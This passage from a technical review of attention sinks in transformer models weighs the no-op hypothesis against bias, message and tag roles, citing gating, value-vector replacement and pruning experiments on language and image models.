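By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next all rely on a minority of their heads, and larger models appear more uneven than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues call this head collapse, after a known problem in which a router keeps choosing the same few experts. In models they trained, the same heads stayed active across different datasets. This is some evidence against the idea that most dormant heads would become active on the right input, though an average can miss a head that is active at only a few important positions.

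As a remedy, they added a penalty for uneven head use to the training objective. In models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, the penalty raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.40 percentage points for every design and size. Head use also became more even and varied more between datasets.

The penalty targets unevenness between heads, not idleness, so this result doesn't necessarily show that idle heads had something useful to add. If every head in a layer had an average gate value of 0.05, the penalty would be zero. Heads that are used more evenly may still need to be off at most positions.

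One minus the sink's weight is an accurate measure of a head's output only if the sink's value vector is close to zero, which isn't true of every head. Fu and colleagues tested this by setting the first token's value vectors to zero in two Qwen3 models, either in all heads or only in those that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks, with MMLU in brackets.

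| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero in strong-sink heads | Set to zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% (75.4%) | 70.4% (75.5%) | 64.1% (50.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9% (79.1%) | 67.1% (79.1%) | 65.9% (74.7%) |

For heads with strong sinks, the result directly supports the no-op hypothesis. These heads give the first token most of their attention, yet removing everything it contributes through them did no harm. Changing all heads lowered the MMLU score by 25 points, which is too much to call negligible, as Fu and colleagues do. Some heads with weaker attention to the first token must therefore use its value vector, so one minus the sink's weight isn't a gate for them.

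A gate value also doesn't measure the size of what passes through it, so a half-open head with long value vectors can write more than a fully open head with short ones. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that attention to the first token is a poor guide to which heads a model can do without, so a low gate value shouldn't by itself count as evidence that a head is wasted.

### The remaining sink in DeepSeek-V4

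Fu and colleagues report that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 still receives substantial attention despite the learned score, but they don't say how much. If heads needed only a null option, the learned score should have been enough, as the zero-value key was in Gu and colleagues' small models.

One possible reason is that the two null options are not equally flexible. The score of the zero-value key varies with the query, so each position can set its own threshold for switching off. DeepSeek-V4's learned score is the same for every query and every length of text, up to a million tokens. A first token with a short value vector could supply the missing flexibility, and the head would then have two null options at once. Fu and colleagues adopt a version of this explanation and propose subtracting the weight on every such option from one:

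$$G_t = 1 - \sum_{j \in S} A_{tj}$$

The set $S$ contains the learned score and any tokens that attract heavy attention but have short value vectors.

Lack of flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because gpt-oss has the same kind of learned score and its attention maps show no sink on the first token. DeepSeek-V4 differs from gpt-oss in many other ways. For example, its attention combines the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into compressed entries, so many heads may be able to attend to the first token only as part of a blend.

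The first token might also contribute something that the learned score can't, since the learned score has no value vector. Measuring the first token's value vectors in the heads that still attend to it would help decide between these explanations. Short vectors would suggest that the token acts as a second off switch, and long ones would suggest that it supplies a useful update.

### Whether better predictions confirm the hypothesis

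Gated models predict better than ordinary ones, but the off switch may not be the reason, because a gate on a head's output also changes what the head can compute. In ordinary attention, the value matrix and the output projection are two linear steps in a row, equivalent to one matrix of limited rank. A gate between them adds a nonlinearity, which lets the head compute functions that no single matrix can.

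Qiu and colleagues tested a gate that can't fall below 0.5, which keeps the nonlinearity but can't switch a head off. It achieved 48% of the full gate's reduction in perplexity and left the sink almost unchanged.

Another of their models replaced the gate with a step that rescales each head's output to a standard size before the output projection. Like the gate, this step adds a nonlinearity, but it makes a no-op harder because it scales small outputs up to the same size as the rest. Perplexity still fell from 6.026 to 5.847, 68% of the full gate's improvement. If most heads badly needed to write nothing at most positions, this change should have raised perplexity.

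Removing more of the sink doesn't lower perplexity by a matching amount either. The gate with one value per head left 7.3% of attention on the first token, and the gate shared by all heads left 30.1%, but their perplexities were 5.792 and 5.801.

Some of the advantage also comes from more stable training. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a 48-layer model from 0.004 to 0.008, the ordinary version's perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated version's rose only from 7.29 to 7.33. They suggest that gating helps by removing the enormous entries, which cause rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. But limiting the size of each block's output didn't stabilize the ordinary model, so the entries can't be the only cause.

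Fu and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on a no-op. To keep the first token's score high, an ordinary head has to point its queries towards that token's key and the other tokens' keys away from it, which leaves less room for distinguishing between useful tokens. An explicit off switch removes this restriction.

Their own comparison shows that the benefit can be small. The table gives average accuracy on the ten benchmarks for models trained without the penalty.

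| Parameters | Ordinary attention | Learned score | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.5% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 42.6% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
| 2 billion | 45.5% | 46.4% | 46.3% |

Both designs had higher average scores than ordinary attention at every size. At 1 billion parameters, however, the ordinary model had the highest average of the three when BoolQ was excluded. BoolQ is a test with yes-or-no questions, and the ordinary model scored only 47% on it. At 0.6 billion parameters, the gated model predicted held-out text slightly worse than the ordinary one.

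The size of the heads' outputs is better evidence for the hypothesis. In the model with output gates, Qiu and colleagues found that the entries of the heads' outputs had an average size of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which was close to the average in the ordinary model. The gated heads therefore wrote about as little as heads with a sink, although they hardly attended to the first token. The gates also suppress some outputs much more than others, since multiplying all the outputs by the average gate value produced fewer near-zero entries than the real gates did.

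This shows that sinks and gates affect a head's output similarly, but it doesn't explain why training favours small outputs. The over-mixing account predicts the same result, as it does for softmax1 and sigmoid attention, because a closed gate also limits mixing.

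## Sinks that write something into the residual stream

When Fu and colleagues removed the first token's contribution from every head of Qwen3-8B, the model did much worse. The model must therefore use something that some heads get from the first token, and the no-op hypothesis doesn't explain what that is.

### Bias, message and tag

Suppose a head puts nearly all its attention on a sink $s$ at many positions. Its output at each of them is then close to the sink's value vector, which may depend on the input $x$. It helps to split that vector into its average over inputs and the deviation from the average:

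$$v_s(x) = \bar v_s + d(x)$$

In a no-op, both parts are close to zero. There are three other possibilities:

- **Bias.** The average is sizeable and the deviation is small, so the head adds the same constant on every input.
- **Message.** The deviation is sizeable, so the head sends information about this particular input to many positions at once.
- **Tag.** The input has several sinks with different value vectors, and different groups of tokens attend to each. Later layers can then tell which group a token belongs to.

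A sink that supplies a bias or a message is a broadcast sink, because every position that attends to it receives the same sizeable update. Broadcast sinks and no-ops look the same in attention maps, but researchers can distinguish them by replacing the sink's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed.

| Role of the sink | Value set to zero | Value replaced by its average | Value taken from another input |
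|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Bias | Large change | Little change | Little change |
| Message | Large change | The message is lost | The other input's message arrives |
| Tag | The group loses its mark | Little change if each sink keeps its own average | Little change if the sinks correspond |

If a tag is the same vector in every text, the replacements in the last two rows make it look like a bias. Exchanging the value vectors of two sinks within one text would be a more specific test, and should make later layers treat each group of tokens as if it were the other.

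The causal mask also limits what these tests can show. A BOS token at the start of a text can attend only to itself, so its value vectors are the same every time, and replacing them with their average or with those from another text changes nothing. Such a token can supply a constant bias but no information about the rest of the text. Only sinks that can attend to other tokens can supply that information, such as a full stop later in the text, or any token in a model without a causal mask.

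### Two toy tasks, one for each kind of sink

Fesser and colleagues trained small models on two tasks, one that requires a no-op and one that requires a message, then replaced the sink's value vector in each.

In the no-op task, the head had to leave some vectors unchanged, and setting the sink's value vector to zero made no difference. To test whether that position could affect the output, Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value vector with an ordinary token's, and the error rose from 0.019 to 0.500. Nearly all of the damage was at the positions that attended to the sink. The attention weights could therefore transmit a large update, and the head wrote little only because the sink's value vector was small. Using the sink's value vector from another input had no effect, but this was guaranteed because the sink was a fixed first token.

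The message task used a two-layer model with one head per layer, and each input contained 32 random vectors. One of them, the source, was the vector that pointed furthest in a fixed direction. The model had to add a rotated copy of the source to every vector:

$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

Here $j^*$ is the position of the source, which varies by input, and $R$ is a fixed rotation. The trained model gave the source 93% of its attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. Fesser and colleagues plotted the value vectors for one solution, and the source's value vector was about as long as any other token's.

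The table gives the results of changing the source's value vector in the second layer. The last column is the error against a different target, in which each vector keeps its own content but receives the source from the other input.

| Value vector at the source | Error on the original target | Error on the target with the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.05 | 1.91 |
| Set to zero | 3.07 | 3.15 |
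| Taken from the source in another input | 1.95 | 0.23 |
| Taken from an ordinary token in another input | 2.01 | 2.12 |

Replacing the source's value vector with the one from the other input transferred that input's message, as expected of a message sink. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector changed the output about as much but brought it no closer to the new target.

Setting a value vector to zero isn't enough to show that it carries a message. In the first layer, doing so raised the error to 4.37, more than in the second layer, but replacing the vector with the one from another input's source raised it only to 0.10. The model therefore relied on something in the vector other than the content of the source.

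### Two clusters of sinks in an image model

Fesser and colleagues then looked for both kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large image transformer from Meta. An image transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. It usually has an extra class token that collects a summary of the picture. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to all the others, and any token could in principle pass information to all the rest.

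They measured two properties of each sink. One was the length of its value vector relative to the other tokens' value vectors. The other was the stable rank of the head's update, which describes how far the update differs in direction between positions. If $U$ is a matrix with one row for the update at each position, then

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\|U\|_F^2}{\|U\|_2^2}$$

The numerator of the stable rank is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest part of that sum that lies along any one direction. If two positions both receive (3, 0), the stable rank is 18/18, or 1. If one receives (3, 0) and the other (0, 3), it is 18/9, or 2. A head that writes the same vector to every position has a stable rank of about 1.

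The sinks formed two clusters. In the early and middle layers, sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as the no-op hypothesis predicts. In deeper layers, sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, and the updates had a stable rank close to 1, as expected of broadcast sinks. OpenAI's CLIP Large, another image model, also had both kinds. In several image models, the sinks moved from the class token in early layers to patches in later ones.

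These two measurements can't distinguish a bias from a message, since both give every position the same vector. Fesser and colleagues therefore replaced value vectors in pretrained image models, as they had in the toy models, and measured how much the patches' final-layer vectors changed.

For the no-op-like sinks, the results of all five interventions by Fesser and colleagues fit a no-op. The change was small when they set the sink's value vector to zero, replaced it with the head's average sink value, or took it from the sink in another image. The change was much larger when they used an ordinary token's value vector, or removed attention to the sink and rescaled the remaining weights.

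Setting the value vector of the broadcast-like sinks to zero changed the final vectors substantially. Replacing it with the average value or the value from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. In the heads tested, these sinks therefore sent largely the same vector for every image. They were closer to a bias than to a message, although the architecture allowed them to carry information about the image.

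Removing the constant changed the model's final representation, so the sink does contribute something. Defenders of the no-op hypothesis could reply that later layers can compensate for a constant, which makes it almost as good as zero. This supports part of the hypothesis, since a head can still use the sink when it has nothing specific to add. It is less clear how much removing the constant would harm the model, because a change in the final vectors doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

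These clusters and interventions all come from image models, and the language-model studies discussed here don't repeat them. The result may not hold in language models, because the main sink in most of them is the first token, which can't attend to later tokens.

### More broadcast-like sinks in a gated image model

An output gate lets a head switch off without a sink, so it should make no-op sinks unnecessary but leave broadcast sinks in place. Fesser and colleagues tested this by training versions of ViT-L, an image transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads each, on ImageNet photographs.

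Two of the versions also had a separate pathway for shared information. In each layer, this pathway computes one weighted average over all the tokens and adds it to every token, scaled by a gate. In the toy message task, a model given a similar pathway still broadcast through attention and came to depend on both. Fesser and colleagues therefore penalized the part of the attention update that all tokens share.

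To count sinks, they looked for heads in which at least 90% of positions gave the same token at least half of their attention. They called a sink no-op-like if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the usual length, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that length. The table gives averages per image and the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's output.

| Model | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks | All sinks | ImageNet accuracy |
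|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 60.2% |
| Gated | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 61.0% |
| Shared pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 54.9% |
| Gate, shared pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op-like sinks, as the hypothesis predicts, but broadcast-like sinks became about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving heads an explicit off switch shifts shared computation towards broadcast sinks.

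The counts don't rule out another possible explanation. In a gated model, a sink needs a short value vector only if the gate is open, because a head with a closed gate can attend to any token and still write almost nothing. The rule would count such a head as having a broadcast-like sink, because it uses the length of the value vector and ignores the gate. The drop from 3.80 to 0.53 doesn't rule this explanation out either, since the penalty also applies to the ungated update. Measuring the update after the gate would show how many of these sinks broadcast anything.

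The numbers are also small. Of the 368 heads in the 23 layers counted, about 0.1% had a sink in the ordinary model and about 1% in the gated model, whereas most heads in large language models have one. The fall in no-op-like sinks, from one in every four images to none, appears only under the lenient counting rule. When Fesser and colleagues required every position to attend to the sink, the ordinary model already had at most 0.02 no-op-like sinks per image. The rise in broadcast-like sinks held under every rule they tried. But they trained each model only once, and the two models with the shared pathway also started from different initial settings.

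It is not known whether gating has the same effect in language models. Qiu and colleagues found much less attention to the first token in their gated model, but that measurement would miss new sinks at other positions.

### Constant biases in Llama 2

The main evidence that sinks act as biases in language models comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Sun, Chen and colleagues studied the few enormous entries that sink tokens have in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, these entries occur on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. At most four appear, always in the same two dimensions, and the largest is roughly 10,000 times the size of a typical entry.

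The entries hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the deviation was only 1.1% of the average. For ordinary entries, the deviation was usually about as large as the average or larger.

Sun and colleagues changed these entries once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

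| Change to the enormous entries | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Accuracy is the average over five benchmarks. Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero did no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that the enormous entries act as fixed biases that the model can't do without.

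The pattern matches the prediction for a bias, but the experiment changed the residual stream instead of the value vectors. The enormous entries also determine the sink token's keys, and Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on these tokens only after the entries appear. Setting the entries to zero therefore removes the sink, as Li found in Llama-3-8B. If the sink was a no-op, removing it would force heads to write mixtures of ordinary value vectors throughout the text, and the model would break down just as badly. Replacing the entries with their average leaves the sink intact, so that change should be harmless under either explanation.

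The no-op reply holds here. The experiment shows that the sink is constant and essential, but not whether its contribution is zero. It is evidence against the sink carrying a message, particularly for the full stop or line break in LLaMA2-7B, which could have picked up information from earlier tokens.

Sun and colleagues also trained models with an extra key and value vector in each attention head to serve as explicit biases, and the enormous entries no longer formed. The no-op hypothesis can explain this result too, because an extra key with a value vector of zero removed the first-token sink just as well in Gu and colleagues' small models.

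In image transformers, designers sometimes add a few learned tokens called registers, which take over as sinks. The researchers who introduced registers suggested that they gather information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues found that registers hold values that don't depend on the image and described them as fixed biases. Fesser and colleagues later found much the same for broadcast-like sinks. They also saw both clusters again in a version of DINOv2-G with registers, where most of the registers' sinks had short value vectors and a smaller group had ones of ordinary length.

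### Changing only the value vector in Llama 3.1

Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran a more direct test by shrinking the first token's value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B. The test is more direct because it changes what the sink contributes while still letting heads attend to it. Perplexity rose, which shows that the model depended on a constant contribution from the sink.

An obvious reply in defense of the no-op hypothesis is that the constant helps cancel what other tokens contribute. Cunningham and Muça Cirone provide evidence for this in one head. They drew a cone around the average direction of the ordinary tokens' value vectors, wide enough to contain 90% of those vectors. The head's smallest outputs lay outside the cone, but moved inside it when they set the sink's value vector to zero. Without the sink, a head with little to contribute would therefore add a small amount of the direction that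 ordinary tokens share.

Cancellation may also explain why Fu and colleagues could remove the first token's contribution without harm from heads with strong sinks, but not from all heads at once. A head with 60% of its attention on the sink has far more left to cancel than one with 99%, which has almost nothing. However, the two experiments used different models and measures of harm, and neither shows that the model uses these vectors only for cancellation.

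### Catch, tag and release

Neither a no-op nor a bias easily explains why some texts have several sinks, or why the later ones depend on the text. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks mark groups of tokens. In their account, the tokens that follow a sink attend to it, which adds the same vector to each token's residual stream. Later layers can use that vector as a tag for the group.

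One illustration is a task in which a model has to average the numbers after a separator. Each token starts as a vector with a number in the first entry and a tag in the second. A number $x$ starts as $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large.

In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. A number $x$ after the separator has a score of $s$ with the separator but only $xx' + 1$ with another number $x'$, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The value matrix erases the first entry of a vector and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator's value vector is $(0, s)$. Adding it changes the number's vector from $(x, -1)$ to about $(x, s-1)$.

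In the sequence 0.5, 0.7, separator, 0.2, 0.4, with $s = 10$, the last two numbers have tags of about 9 after the first layer, and everything else has a tag of about 0. The second layer can use the product of two tokens' tags as the attention score. The last token then gives each tagged number a score of about 81 and everything else about 0, so it attends almost equally to 0.2 and 0.4. The first entry of the result is 0.30, the correct average.

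The separator is a strong sink here, and its value vector is as far from zero as it can be. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that tasks like averaging require the mechanism, but their theorem shows only that a model with these particular weights solves the task. Unlike Ran-Milo's proof for a single head, it doesn't rule out other solutions.

The main evidence from a trained model comes from Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model. In one head in layer 3, two tokens served as sinks for different parts of a prompt. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the head's outputs to their main directions of variation, the prompt's tokens grouped by the sink they attended to. Similar groups appeared in the residual stream at layer 17.

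Some of this would happen whether or not the model used the tags. If two sinks have slightly different value vectors, the outputs of a head that attends to one or the other will form two groups. The residual stream carries the head's output to later layers, and neighbouring tokens may resemble each other for other reasons. The groups show that a tag is available at layer 17, but not that any later head uses it.

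Zhang and colleagues also tested the account by pruning Phi-3 Medium, removing half its weights with each of three methods. OATS keeps a simple component of the weight matrices that seems to produce the sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT lost some of the sinks. The three pruned models had similar accuracy on MMLU without worked examples. As the number of examples in the prompt rose to five, the OATS model became more accurate than the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. This fits the idea that tags help a model distinguish the examples. But pruning half of a model's weights changes far more than its sinks, and OATS may have preserved other abilities that a model needs to learn from examples.

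The no-op reply is strongest for the first token. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier accounts, including the off-switch account, describe the first-token sink correctly, and that tagging applies to later sinks. Later sinks could still be no-ops, since a head could use more than one null token. A short value vector wouldn't settle the question, because even a short vector in a fixed direction can be a readable tag. Swapping the two sinks' value vectors would be a better test.

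### Heads with similar sinks and opposite effects

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) studied models that process video, audio and text together. They removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time and tested it on AVHBench, which measures whether audio causes a model to hallucinate sights or video causes it to hallucinate sounds. The table lists six of the heads.

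| Head | Sink score | Change, imagined sights | Change, imagined sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |
| Layer 14, head 12 | 0.75 | −1.32% | −0.44% |

All six heads attended heavily to sinks, but removing some of the heads improved the results and removing others made them worse. Yoo and colleagues conclude that sink attention doesn't show whether a head is redundant, which agrees with what Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in text models. Yoo and colleagues also suggest that the sinks' value vectors must carry functional information.

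The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Removing a head removes everything it writes, including its output at positions where it attends to tokens other than the sink. A head with a sink score of 0.88 may still contribute something important through its remaining attention, even if its sink contributes nothing. The improvements are small, and some can be expected by chance when researchers test many heads and pick out the largest changes. The experiment therefore doesn't refute the no-op hypothesis.

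Yoo and colleagues set the largest entry of the sinks' keys to zero. Attention to the sinks mostly disappeared, and accuracy on two video benchmarks fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. The no-op hypothesis also predicts this damage because the change, like removing the enormous entries in Llama 2, takes away the tokens that heads attend to in order to do nothing.

Two other experiments test the role of the value vectors more directly. In one, Yoo and colleagues rotated heads' outputs at non-sink positions towards the sink's value vector, keeping their length the same. Accuracy on AVHBench's three tests rose by between 0.3 and 0.7 points, and attention to the sinks fell. They argue that the model needed less attention to the sink once it received the sink's direction in another way. The pure no-op hypothesis doesn't predict this, because if the sink's value vector contributes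 nothing, its direction shouldn't matter. But the gains are small, and rotating every output also changes what the heads pass on from ordinary tokens.

In the other experiment, they relaxed the causal mask so that the sink tokens could read the tokens after them, collect information about the video, and pass it on. The heads' outputs at the sink positions stayed almost the same, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.25 points on any test. Like the broadcast-like sinks in image models, these sinks behaved as constants even when they had access to information they could pass on. Since the model had learned its sinks with the mask in place, the result doesn't show what they would carry if the model had trained without one.
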